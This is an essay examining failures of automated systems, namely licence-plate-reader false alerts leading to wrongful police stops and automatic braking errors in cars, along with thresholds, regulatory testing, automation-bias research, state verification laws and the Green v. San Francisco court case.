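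A department that cared about drivers as much as about itself could also set the threshold at 9 percent. A false alert leads to a wrongful stop only if the officer misses the mistake. If officers catch 95 percent of false alerts, each one does an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units of harm and takes a few seconds to check, so it makes sense to send alerts that are probably wrong. If officers catch only half, the average harm rises to 5 units and the threshold to 50 percent. A low threshold may therefore come from indifference to drivers or from too much faith in the officers' check, and we can't tell which from the alerts alone.

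The threshold should also depend on why police want the car. According to the Institute for Justice (2026), police in DeKalb County, Georgia, wrongly pulled over one driver twice after Flock cameras flagged her new car for supposed insurance violations. If missing an uninsured car does 0.5 units of harm and a wrongful stop still does 10, police should be 95 percent sure before they stop anyone.

The Range Rover alerts fail even the lax version of this test. A hundred plates fit the pattern, from 34 00 DTM to 34 99 DTM, and only one was missing. An alert had about a 1 percent chance of having found the right one if all hundred were on the road, or 5 percent if only 20 were. To justify a threshold of 1 percent, someone would have to rate a false alert at about 0.05 units, making it a two-hundredth as bad as a wrongful stop. It seems more likely that nobody did the calculation, and that a rule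 meant for partial plates was left running on an entry nobody had marked as partial.

### Who sets the thresholds

If the externality explanation is right, we should expect the people who set thresholds to be careless about mistakes that harm strangers. The evidence on plate readers is mixed, partly because no single party sets the whole threshold.

Flock decides how confident its software must be in a reading before it sends an alert. In The Drive's *Flock’s CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, gave the example of a five-letter plate on which the software is 99 percent sure of four letters and 80 percent sure of the last. He said Flock would not send that alert. If the errors are independent, the whole reading has about a 77 percent chance of being right (0.99⁴ × 0.8). A company that ignored the harm from false alarms would have no reason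 to withhold the alert, so Langley's account counts against the simplest version of the explanation.

But the filter only measures confidence in the characters, and the formula requires the probability that police want the car. For Feder's plate, the software could have assigned 99 percent confidence to every character while the alert had a 1 percent chance of being right. Roseville's many misreads also suggest that the filter has not always worked well, at least on older hardware.

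Langley declined to say where the cut-off is because he didn't think the number mattered much, and said instead that officers doubt fewer than one alert in a million. A few weeks later, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) put the rate at fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts. Roseville's police alone found 1,011 misreads in two years. At nine per million, it would take more than 112 million alerts to produce that many. Roseville's count may be older than the alerts Flock is describing, but more likely few officers report errors, since an officer who sees that the plate is wrong and drives on has no particular reason to file anything.

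Police departments set a second threshold when they decide what officers must do before a stop and how they should carry it out. Fadden said his officers boxed the Range Rover in because a stolen plate is a felony, and they had to assume that the driver might be armed and try to escape. One of the officers told Feder that police in Minneapolis would have drawn their guns. A false alert based on the same evidence is therefore more dangerous in one city than in another.

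Only the department that made the entry could correct it. Plymouth's police could have told Flock to stop sending them alerts for 34 DTM, a feature the company calls suppression, but this would not have affected any other city. Langley would like the FBI to let any police force challenge an entry, which would then be removed unless the force that made it objected within a day or a week. He also wants entries to expire after 7 or 30 days unless someone renews them, as Flock requires for local lists. Both changes would clear out a lot of bad entries, but they would also remove entries for some cars that are still stolen, whenever a busy detective forgot to object or renew. The matching rule involves the same trade-off.

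Feder's stop did eventually hurt Flock, because his city banned its cameras. But Feder works for a national outlet and millions of people saw his story, and few drivers can make a wrongful stop hurt the vendor that much. Even so, Flock seems to have kept its matching rule. Feder had suggested that alerts should at least point out extra characters, which Thomas called fair feedback. *Flock Admits Failures That Put Innocent People at Risk* (Feder, 2026) lists the changes the company announced in August: stricter audits, shorter data retention and mandatory case codes for searches. In its own statement, Flock doesn't mention any change to partial matching. It says the software compares both the plate and the state with the hot list, but that would not have helped here, since all the plates were from New Jersey.

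Carmakers have tended to err in the opposite direction, toward braking too rarely. Phantom braking annoys the car's buyer, who complains to the dealer. When a car fails to brake for a stationary vehicle, some of the harm falls on people who never chose the system. The three people who died in the two BlueCruise crashes were all drivers of the stationary cars. If a preventable crash is 200 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake when the chance that braking would prevent a crash exceeds about 0.5 percent. A carmaker that counted only a tenth of the crash's harm would set that threshold at 4.8 percent.

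So the explanation predicts too many alerts from plate readers and too little braking from cars, which is roughly what happened. I would still not rely on it heavily. Ford said it was worried about how sudden braking would affect surrounding traffic, and those drivers are strangers too. Walter Huang died in his own Tesla, so misses also harm owners. And neither Flock nor Ford has published anything showing how it weighed these harms, if it did.

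### What a braking test measures

Regulators can push carmakers towards a different threshold by making cars pass a test. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) sets that test. NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024 and amended it that November. It requires all new light vehicles to have a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians.

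No car has to meet the automatic emergency braking rule yet. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) makes the amended rule effective from January 27, 2025, but carmakers were to have until September 1, 2029, to comply. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) add in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that a freeze by the Trump administration left carmakers unsure whether the rule would take effect. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 1, 2031. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called this an unnecessary delay.

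People want a car that brakes when it should and otherwise leaves the driver alone. A regulator can't test that directly, so the standard uses a set of test-track runs as a proxy. The car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

A car that braked for everything could meet those requirements, so the standard also includes two false-activation tests, both at 50 mph. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car fails either test if its system adds 0.25 *g* or more of braking to any the driver applies.

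A car could pass both tests and still brake for no reason on the road. The limit of 0.25 *g* equals a loss of about 5.5 mph per second. Tesla owners complained of losing 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds. The gentlest of those events, at 3.3 mph per second, would have been within the limit. The standard would not have applied to any of them anyway, because it covers emergency braking and the complaints that NHTSA investigated concerned cruise control. Testing a car with a steel plate also doesn't measure how it reacts to shadows.

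Even for steel plates, a few clean runs prove little. A car that wrongly brakes for one plate in 1,000 will pass a single run 99.9 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a false alarm, and would then have to repeat the process for bridges. The tests are worth running because they can catch a car that brakes for half the plates it encounters. But cars pass so many harmless objects that low error rates cause most needless braking, and the tests can't detect rates that low.

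The collision tests have gaps too. In the track runs, the vehicle ahead is stationary, moving slowly or braking, and the test car has a clear view of it. Both BlueCruise crashes happened at speeds above 70 mph, after a car that had been hiding the stationary one swerved out of the way. The standard also doesn't test junctions, where none of the cars in AAA's 2022 tests avoided a collision with a car crossing their path.

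Consumer ratings are also proxies, and carmakers pay attention to them because they help sell cars. NHTSA planned to add lane-keeping and pedestrian braking to its five-star programme for the 2026 model year. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that NHTSA postponed the changes by a year after a carmakers' group complained that the agency had not published its pedestrian test procedures. The complaint is reasonable, but it also shows that manufacturers want to know exactly how a test works before they build a car for it.

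Twenty manufacturers promised to fit emergency braking to nearly all their American cars, under an agreement that relied on an older proxy. A braking system qualified if it cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car could therefore qualify even if it struck the test target at 15 mph in the 25 mph test.

### When the test becomes the target

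In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in the economy tend to break down once a government tries to use them for control. People now use "Goodhart's law" for the more general claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose a team working on automatic braking can either improve the car's recognition of all pedestrians or tune it to the dummy that the testers use. Before anyone publishes a rating, the team has no reason to care about the dummy, so a good score is a sign of a good system. Once sales depend on the rating, tuning for the dummy may be the cheapest way to raise it. The score then goes up but becomes a weaker indicator of how well the car recognizes real pedestrians. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the team may simply be fixing the failures that the test reveals.

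Nothing in the public record suggests that carmakers have cheated on emergency-braking tests, as some have on other tests. Volkswagen's diesel software, for example, recognised when a car was undergoing an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only then. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

There are signs of the milder problem. By the early 2020s almost every new car earned top marks in IIHS's test at 12 and 25 mph, so the institute introduced one at 31 to 43 mph that added a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets. In the first round, in 2024, only one of ten small SUVs got the top rating. This result fits Goodhart's law, but it would also happen if carmakers had honestly improved their brakes and the new test was much harder.

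Comparing test scores with crashes is a better check. In AAA's tests at up to 35 mph, the share of collisions that cars avoided rose from 51 percent for 2017 and 2018 models to 100 percent for 2024 models. On real roads, the PARTS study found that the reduction in rear-end crashes grew only from 46 percent for 2015–2017 models to 52 percent for 2021–2023 models. The model years don't line up and real crashes happen at all speeds, so we shouldn't expect the two figures to move together exactly. But braking improved much less on the road than the track results would suggest, so I think the test scores are a useful but imperfect proxy for preventing crashes.

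Flock's count of human-reported errors is a weaker measure than any of these. It would fall if the cameras improved, but also if officers got tired of reporting errors. In his August statement, Langley said that Flock's cameras detected more than 20,000 stolen cars in July. He gave no figure for wrongful stops there, although he told The Drive that he wanted the likelihood of one to be zero. A company that counts the stolen cars it detects every month, but not wrongful stops, will find it much easier to improve the first number.

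### Sorting the failures

A simple way to classify a failure is to ask what would have prevented the harm. If perfect sensors and perfect recognition would have been enough, it was a robustness failure. If the information people had entered would also have had to be correct, the fault was in the data. If the harm would have happened even then, it was a specification failure, meaning that the rule itself specified the wrong thing.

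| What happened | Type of failure | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads in Toledo, Sherwood and Roseville | Robustness | Reading the characters correctly |
| Brookfield and Hercules stops | Data | Removing the old entry |
| Aurora SUV matched with a motorcycle | Specification | Comparing the state and type of vehicle |
| Range Rover stops | Data and specification | Entering the full plate, or exact matching |
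| Teslas braking on clear roads | Probably robustness | Telling shadows from objects, if shadows were the cause |
| BlueCruise's emergency braking at night | Robustness | Recognising the stationary car sooner |
| BlueCruise's cruise control at motorway speed | Specification | Letting it slow down for stationary vehicles |
| San Diego arrests | None of these | Officers checking when and where the camera took the picture |

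The Ford entries are related, because a robustness problem led to a specification problem. Ford had its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at high speed because its sensors were poor at distinguishing cars from bridges. With better sensors, Ford could have dropped the rule.

Aurora would belong with the misreads if the camera had got the state wrong.

Of the 36 wrongful stops and arrests in the Institute for Justice's list, nine were misreads, which are robustness failures, and nine came from old or incorrect entries, which are data failures. Only two look like specification failures. The other 16 either involved officers choosing the wrong car or person or were described too briefly to classify. By this count, the wrong objective was a minor cause of wrongful stops, but the count probably understates its role because a short news story is more likely to mention a wrong character than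 a matching rule. A bad entry also does more damage when the rules let it match a hundred plates or stay active for years.

### Is a matching rule an objective?

Someone could object that these failures have nothing to do with objectives. In AI research, a proxy objective usually means a quantity that a learning system tries to maximise, such as a score in a game. The worry is that the system will search through many possible behaviours and find one that scores well but that nobody wanted. Flock's matching rule does no such search. It compares two strings of text and always gives the same answer for the same pair. Software engineers call this kind of failure a requirements error, and calling it a misaligned objective makes an ordinary bug sound like a deeper problem.

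People can do the searching, even if the system itself does not. Engineers train plate-reading software to score well on labelled images, and they adjust confidence cut-offs until the error figures look acceptable. Carmakers change a braking system, test it and keep the changes that improve its results. Both processes shape the system around a measurable target (correct characters, reported errors, collisions avoided on a track), even if the finished product follows fixed rules.

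I think the reply works for thresholds, trained recognition software and braking tests, but not for the matching rule. As far as anyone outside Flock knows, the company didn't arrive at partial matching by tuning it against a score. Police asked for it, according to Thomas, and Flock built it. "Specification failure" describes that accurately, and calling it a "proxy objective" as well adds nothing.

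The distinction affects how easily engineers can find such faults in advance. An engineer who had read the matching rule and considered a missing digit could have predicted the Range Rover stops without testing any cameras, but reading the millions of numbers in a trained neural network would not have shown anyone which stationary cars it would miss at night.

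## Why do officers and drivers go along with a wrong output?

Shortly after midnight on September 27, 2026, Kimberly Yadon was driving two 15-year-olds, her daughter Ayana Yadon-Smith and a friend, home from a homecoming bonfire in Gunnison, Colorado. A Flock camera had photographed their car and sent Officer Chester Morris an alert for a stolen vehicle. The plate in the alert differed from Yadon's by one character.

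According to Focal News' *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint after Flock camera misread* (2026), a local account based on Morris's report and body-camera video, Morris then asked dispatch to run the plate, and dispatch found no record of a stolen car. He asked for another search with the letter O in place of a zero, which also found nothing. Morris kept following the car out of town, with two sheriff's deputies behind him, and decided to make a "felony stop", another name for a high-risk stop.

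Yadon pulled into a ditch, and her daughter held her hands out of the window. Morris drew his handgun and ordered the passengers out one at a time. Then he recognised Yadon-Smith from his work at her school and lowered the gun. "This will probably be the wrong vehicle. I know these kids," he told the deputies. After Yadon drove away, dispatch told him the stolen plate belonged to a trailer.

Morris tried to check the alert, but two of his checks could hardly have helped him. He wrote that the picture was blurry and that its third character looked to him like a K, which matched the car. But, as in Aurora, the picture showed the car that had just passed the camera, so it was bound to match. His second search may have been equally uninformative, because the FBI's database treats O and zero as the same character. Only the first search was of much use. The stolen plate did have a record, so he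 had almost certainly given dispatch Yadon's real number and received a correct answer.

### What automation bias doesn't explain

Morris followed the alert after two contrary replies from dispatch, which fits the definition of automation bias, but he may not have believed the alert very strongly. Focal News' *Gunnison family demands accountability after Flock camera error* (2026) quotes him telling Yadon, "I was just making sure." If that was his reasoning, he had doubts and used an armed stop to settle them. He would then have erred less by trusting the camera than by thinking that a wrongful stop does little harm.

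Darkness explains the blurry picture, but dispatch's searches didn't depend on the light. A poor picture should have made Morris give the radio replies more weight.

Police training, not automation bias, explains the gun. Many police forces train officers to treat any suspected stolen car as a possible confrontation with an armed criminal, and officers follow that training once they decide to make the stop. The encounter would have been much less frightening if Morris, with the same mistaken belief, had walked up to the window and asked for the car's papers.

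The family has asked whether race played a part. Yadon is white, and her daughter and the friend, a boy, are Black. Morris patted down only the boy. He may have done so because of the boy's race, because he was male, or for some other reason, and we can't tell which from a single stop. The camera flagged the car without regard to the race of the people in it, but race could have affected Morris's decision to carry on after dispatch had found nothing. Learning whether race affects such decisions would require comparing how often officers abandon an unconfirmed alert with white drivers and with Black drivers.

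The deputies didn't correct him either. When Morris asked one of them whether dispatch had reported the car as stolen, the deputy said he had run the same search and found no record. Each of them might have assumed that another officer knew more. The police department later apologised and stopped responding to Flock alerts.

Officers can also cling to a conclusion when there is no misread and no hurry. In September 2025, a police sergeant in Columbine Valley, Colorado, accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a package. "You know we have cameras in that town," he told her at her front door, in a recording described in CBS News' *Flock cameras lead Colorado police to wrong suspect*. When she told him she had evidence that cleared her, he yelled at her over the phone, according to 404 Media's *Cop Used Flock to Wrongfully Accuse a Woman*. Calling this automation bias stretches the term, because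 a plate reader can record that a car was in town, but it was the sergeant who concluded that Elser was the thief.

### Experiments on automation bias

Most later work builds on an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). In a simulated flight task, students had to keep a target centred while watching a set of gauges. Some also had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention, while the others had only the gauges. The gauges were always correct. The aid was usually right, but the researchers made it fail in two ways.

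Sometimes the aid stayed silent when a gauge showed a problem. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 percent of these events, and students with it responded correctly to only 59 percent. The researchers called a missed event of this kind an error of omission. At other times the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students followed the bad advice about 65 percent of the time, which is an error of commission. (There is no comparable figure for the other group, since they had no advice to follow.)

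An officer who acts on a false alert makes an error of commission. Most driver-assistance crashes involve errors of omission, in which the car gives no warning and the driver doesn't notice the hazard. The comparison between people with and without the aid is strongest as evidence for omission errors, because the people with the aid did worse.

Professionals make these errors too, not only students with little at stake in a simulator. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false engine-fire warning that the other instruments did not support. All the pilots who faced the warning shut the engine down. Afterwards, about two-thirds of them remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

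Those false memories are a reason to be cautious about police reports. The officer in Sherwood, Arkansas, wrote that he had "confirmed" a plate ending in Y, but the actual plate ended in X. He may have skipped the check and covered up the omission, or he may have looked at the plate and seen the letter he expected.

In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that both kinds of error come largely from how people divide their attention. When an aid is usually right, people gradually shift their attention to other tasks, and they shift more of it when nothing bad happens. Some people stop checking the raw information. Others look at it but don't take it in, which may be what happened in Sherwood.

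They found that practice did not cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Both experts and teams were vulnerable. So it would be unwise to rely on telling officers that cameras make mistakes. The officers in Sherwood seem to have known this already. According to the Institute for Justice, one of them conceded that the cameras weren't perfect as they uncuffed the couple.

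*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer experiment on people with much more training than that. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot, and could choose whether to use it. One randomly assigned group received sound advice on every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors on three of the six.

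The doctors scored an average of 84.9 percent with sound advice and 73.3 percent when the advice contained errors in half the cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had good advice, the group given bad advice scored about 23 points lower on the other three. Some of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice, and the trial had no group without a chatbot to separate the two effects. A doctor with a written case has more time than an officer following a car at night, so the size of the effect may be different in policing.

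### Roseville's checks

Roseville, California, where 71 percent of the alerts in one police review were misreads, says that none of those misreads led to a stop or an arrest. The Roseville Police Department lists what its staff must do after an alert:

1. A dispatcher compares the plate in the photograph with the plate on the hot list.
2. The dispatcher contacts the agency that listed the plate and asks whether police still want the car.
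3. If the plate appears to match, officers search the area where the camera saw it.
4. An officer looks at the physical plate and confirms that it matches the hot list.
5. The officer reads the number to the dispatcher over the radio.
6. Officers may make a stop only once the department has confirmed that there is still an active criminal violation associated with the vehicle.

The dispatcher checks the alert before the officer does. The dispatcher makes this first comparison at a desk, with no car to follow, and if the plate in the photograph is plainly different, no officer needs to look for the car. The call to the listing agency also adds information that neither the camera nor the officer has, whereas a second person who only looks at the same alert may make the same mistake. In Gunnison, by contrast, the officer who received the alert also judged the picture, interpreted dispatch's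 answers and decided whether to make the stop.

If Morris had followed Roseville's rules, he could not have stopped Yadon. Her plate didn't match the hot list, and nobody could have confirmed an active violation on a car with no record.

But Roseville's clean record doesn't show how much the procedure helps in general. The figures come from the department itself, which had an interest in showing that its bad cameras had hurt nobody. Even if the figures are right, zero stops from 1,011 misreads doesn't rule out a substantial risk. If officers had a chance to stop the car after every misread, the true rate of wrongful stops could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If they found the car only a tenth of the time, they had about 100 chances, and the rate could be as high as 3 percent.

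The cameras' frequent errors may even have helped, because Roseville's staff knew that most alerts were wrong and so had good reason to look closely. People obey an alarm less readily when it is often false. Joachim Meyer (2001) called this low *compliance* and distinguished it from *reliance*, which is staying relaxed while the alarm is silent. Officers whose alerts are right 95 percent of the time might follow the same six steps with less care. Roseville also had only about two of these alerts a day. The Los Angeles police cars studied by the city's inspector general flagged about 97 different plates a day, and a dispatcher who had to telephone another agency about each one might start to skip steps.

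A better test would compare similar cities before and after they adopted such checks, or have one department introduce them in randomly chosen districts first. Until someone runs such a test, the case for Roseville's procedure rests mainly on its design and on the fact that it would have prevented several of the documented wrongful stops.

### What the law requires

Few states require officers to verify a plate-reader alert before a stop. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association (2025) counted 23 states with laws or rules on plate readers as of September 2025, but many of those rules concern who may use the cameras. According to Jalopnik, New York University's Policing Project lists six states that require verification before a stop: Kentucky, Montana, New Hampshire, Oregon, Virginia and Washington. California does not, so Roseville's procedure is stricter than state law. The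 Los Angeles rule, as quoted by the Los Angeles Police Commission, says officers "shall attempt to verify" an alert, so they can comply even if the attempt fails.

State laws differ in what they require officers to compare. Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Automated license plate reader*, in force since July 15, 2026, requires an officer or dispatcher to confirm by eye that the scanned plate matches the alert. That should catch most misreads if the photograph is legible, but the statute doesn't require anyone to check whether the car is still wanted.

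Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*, an alert alone is not reasonable suspicion, the legal standard for stopping a car. The officer must either find an independent reason for the stop or confirm that the plate "or identifying characteristics of a vehicle" match the database. The Virginia State Police (2025) repeat the rule in their policy. Because the rule says "or" rather than "and" in describing what must match, an officer could perhaps satisfy it with a matching plate number on the wrong kind of vehicle, as in Aurora, where police were looking for a motorcycle and stopped an SUV.

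Unless officers have independent grounds for a stop, Washington requires them to confirm by eye that the plate matches the plate reader's image, and "by other means" that the number is in one of the permitted databases (bill summary, Association of Washington Cities, 2026). The governor signed the bill on March 30, 2026 (Washington State Legislature, *Automated License Plate Reader Systems*, 2026). Morris would have passed the image check, since the image was of Yadon's car, but he would have failed the database check because of dispatch's replies.

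This table applies the rules to three kinds of mistake, assuming that officers follow them and have no independent reason for the stop.

| Rule | Misread plate (Gunnison) | Same characters, wrong vehicle (Aurora) | Stale entry (Brookfield) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Prevents the stop if the photograph is legible | Probably allows it | Allows it |
| Virginia | Prevents it | May allow it | Allows it |
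| Washington | Prevents it | Probably allows it | Allows it |
| Roseville | Prevents it | Probably prevents it | Prevents it if the listing agency answers correctly |

None of the three state laws screens out stale entries, because the plate really is in the database. Virginia requires police to use databases that are updated at least every 24 hours, or as soon as practicable after an update becomes available, but this doesn't help if nobody has cleared the record. Only a call to the listing agency would reliably catch the kind of error behind Oak Park's mistaken stops.

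Virginia's penalty for skipping the check is also poorly suited to wrongful stops. Prosecutors can't use evidence from a stop that broke the rule. That gives officers a reason to be careful when they expect to find a criminal, but stopping someone like Yadon produces no evidence to exclude.

Virginia may still produce useful data. Every agency there with plate readers must report how many cars it stopped because of alerts, and the race, age and gender of the drivers. The law doesn't require agencies to report how many of those stops were mistakes. Adding that number would give the first statewide rate of wrongful stops and show whether some groups of drivers are wrongly stopped more often than others.

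### Watching a car that rarely needs help

A driver using Autopilot or a similar system has to keep watching, perhaps for hours, for the rare moment when the car stops steering or braking correctly, usually with no alert to check.

People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even highly motivated people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers automate a task because people do it imperfectly, and then give people the harder task of supervising the machine.

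People are much worse at catching automation failures when they have other tasks to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simple simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. When the automation was consistently reliable, people became bad at catching its failures after about 20 minutes. They caught failures very well when watching the gauges was their only task. A driver whose only task is watching the road might therefore manage for a while, but picking up a phone is tempting when the car needs so little help.

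NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, EA22002, is the largest official study of real crashes of this kind. The agency began looking into Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using it had hit parked emergency vehicles, and upgraded the case in June 2022. Before closing the investigation in April 2024, it reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

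NHTSA set aside about half of the crashes because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least hit less hard. In another 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111 it left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the automatic steering.

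The agency also estimated that in 59 crashes the driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. At 65 mph, a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds, but a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard can stop in about 96 metres. In most of the crashes that NHTSA analysed, the driver braked or steered late or not at all.

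NHTSA blamed Autopilot's design, which let the system operate in many situations it could not handle reliably and did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. The agency thought the name might also lead people to expect too much. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

These numbers cover only crashes, not the times a driver looked up soon enough to avoid one, so they can't show how often drivers stop paying attention. They also miss some crashes, because Tesla mostly received data when an airbag or similar device had fired, and NHTSA estimated that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to police. Still, drivers had five seconds' notice in dozens of the crashes. Sudden hazards can't account for those, and they are hard to explain without inattention.

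In December 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars. The remedy was a software update that made the visual warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver turned on automatic steering, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. When NHTSA closed EA22002, it opened recall query RQ24009 to find out whether the update was adequate. Cars with the update had already crashed, and Tesla had said that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. The query was still open in late 2025.

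### How drivers respond to reminders

Autopilot originally measured attention by whether the driver applied a small turning force to the steering wheel. This is a loose proxy for watching the road, since a driver can tug the wheel while reading a text message.

In an IIHS study published in 2024, 14 people each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the car to detect. Drivers soon learned to respond quickly, so many fewer warnings escalated after the first week.

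The researchers took this as evidence that escalating reminders change behaviour, and they clearly do. But drivers also learned how long they could look away or take their hands off the wheel before the next reminder. A driver who has learned the timing can get fewer serious warnings without watching the road any more than before. The study covered only one model of car and 14 drivers who were new to the system, so it can't show how common this is.

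An earlier IIHS study, from 2020, followed drivers as they got used to a Volvo that combined steering assistance with cruise control. After a month of learning that the car usually stayed in its lane, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without assistance.

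Many newer cars point a camera at the driver's face instead, which tracks attention more closely. In AAA tests published in 2022, camera-based systems warned inattentive drivers about 50 seconds sooner, on average, than systems that relied on the steering wheel. But a camera doesn't guarantee good monitoring. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial-automation systems, including whether they could detect a driver looking away or holding a phone. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Ford's BlueCruise, which has a driver-facing camera, was in use in both of the fatal 2024 crashes involving distracted drivers.

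Even perfect tracking of the driver's eyes would not ensure that the driver steps in when the car fails. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 drivers supervise a very reliable car on a closed track for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid a stationary vehicle or a large bag in its path. The researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the drivers crashed while looking at the object.

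Those drivers had seen the hazard. They apparently expected the car to deal with it, and realised too late that it wouldn't. A camera would have recorded all 21 as attentive. So camera-based monitoring can probably prevent many crashes in which drivers are looking at their phones, but it can't detect whether someone looking at the road is ready to take over.

### When is it reasonable to trust the machine?

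Relying on a system that is usually right isn't always a bias. An officer who doubted every alert would catch fewer stolen cars, and a driver who second-guessed every automatic brake application could cause crashes. Someone who follows an aid that is right 99 times out of 100 will do very well overall, but can look foolish in experiments because researchers often build them around the occasions when the aid is wrong.

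The argument depends on how often the system is right, how much harm its errors do and how easy it is to check. For an officer with an alert, suppose again that a wrongful stop does 10 units of harm and letting a stolen car escape does 5. Suppose also that a check catches every false alert, but the delay lets 2 percent of the stolen cars get away. If 95 percent of alerts are correct, making stops without checking does an average of 0.5 units of harm per alert (5 percent of 10). Checking does about 0.1 units (2 percent of 5, on 95 percent of alerts). Checking does less harm unless about 99 percent or more of the alerts are correct.

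The figures from Roseville, Los Angeles and Oak Park, which range from 29 percent to about two-thirds, are nowhere near that. The exact harms are invented, but the delay would have to be far more harmful, or wrongful stops far less so, for unchecked trust to make sense at those rates.

Trust was even less reasonable in Gunnison, because Morris had already checked with dispatch. Suppose that 90 percent of his alerts were normally correct, and that dispatch fails to find the record of a stolen car 2 percent of the time, perhaps because someone mishears a letter. Out of 1,000 alerts, dispatch would find no record for the 100 false ones and for 18 of the 900 correct ones. After one reply of "no record", the chance that the car was stolen would be 18 in 118, or about 15 percent, so even an officer who trusted the cameras a great deal could have good reason to let the car go. With alerts as unreliable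 as Roseville's, the chance would be below 1 percent.

Drivers have a better excuse, because checking the car means paying attention all the time, and almost all of that effort is unnecessary. But the errors also do far more harm. Suppose a car meets a serious hazard it can't handle only once every 20,000 miles, and its driver is looking away a quarter of the time. If the hazards come at random and the driver avoids a crash whenever he is looking, he will crash about once every 80,000 miles. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, so he would crash about six times as often.

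The driver couldn't learn this from experience in any reasonable time. After 10,000 miles without a failure, he could be 95 percent confident only that serious failures happen less often than once every 3,300 miles. At 13,000 miles a year, he would wait about 18 months, on average, for his first serious failure.

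## Who is held responsible?

After a wrongful stop in the United States, the driver's main legal remedy is a federal civil-rights suit against the officers and their city. To win, the driver must show that police violated the Constitution. A wrong alert isn't enough, because officers may stop a car if they have reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest a crime, even if the suspicion turns out to be mistaken. These cases therefore depend on what the officers knew and what they could easily have checked.

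### Denise Green's case

The leading case began in San Francisco in 2009, when police made Denise Green kneel and handcuffed her after a plate reader misread her license plate. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, issued the opinion, *Denise Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014).

Green's plate was 5SOW350, but the reader on a passing patrol car misread it as 5SOW750. It was 11:15 at night, and the photograph was too blurry to read. The two officers in the car had a suspect in custody and could not follow her. One of them, Alberto Esparza, radioed the misread number to dispatch and asked whether the plate was wanted. It was, but it belonged to a grey GMC truck. Esparza said he had seen a dark Lexus but did not say whether he had checked its plate.

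Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard all this and then saw Green's burgundy Lexus go by. He noticed that the first three characters of the plate matched, but the misread character was the fifth. He followed her while he waited for backup and stopped behind her at a red light with a clear view of the plate, but he never read the rest of it. Once backup arrived, he made a high-risk stop. He later admitted that if he had read the whole plate, he would have had no grounds to stop her.

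San Francisco trained its officers to compare the plate by eye and then confirm that the number was wanted. But the city had no policy on which officer should do the first check when one car received the alert and another made the stop. Esparza did only the second check, on the wrong number, and Kim apparently assumed that Esparza had done both.

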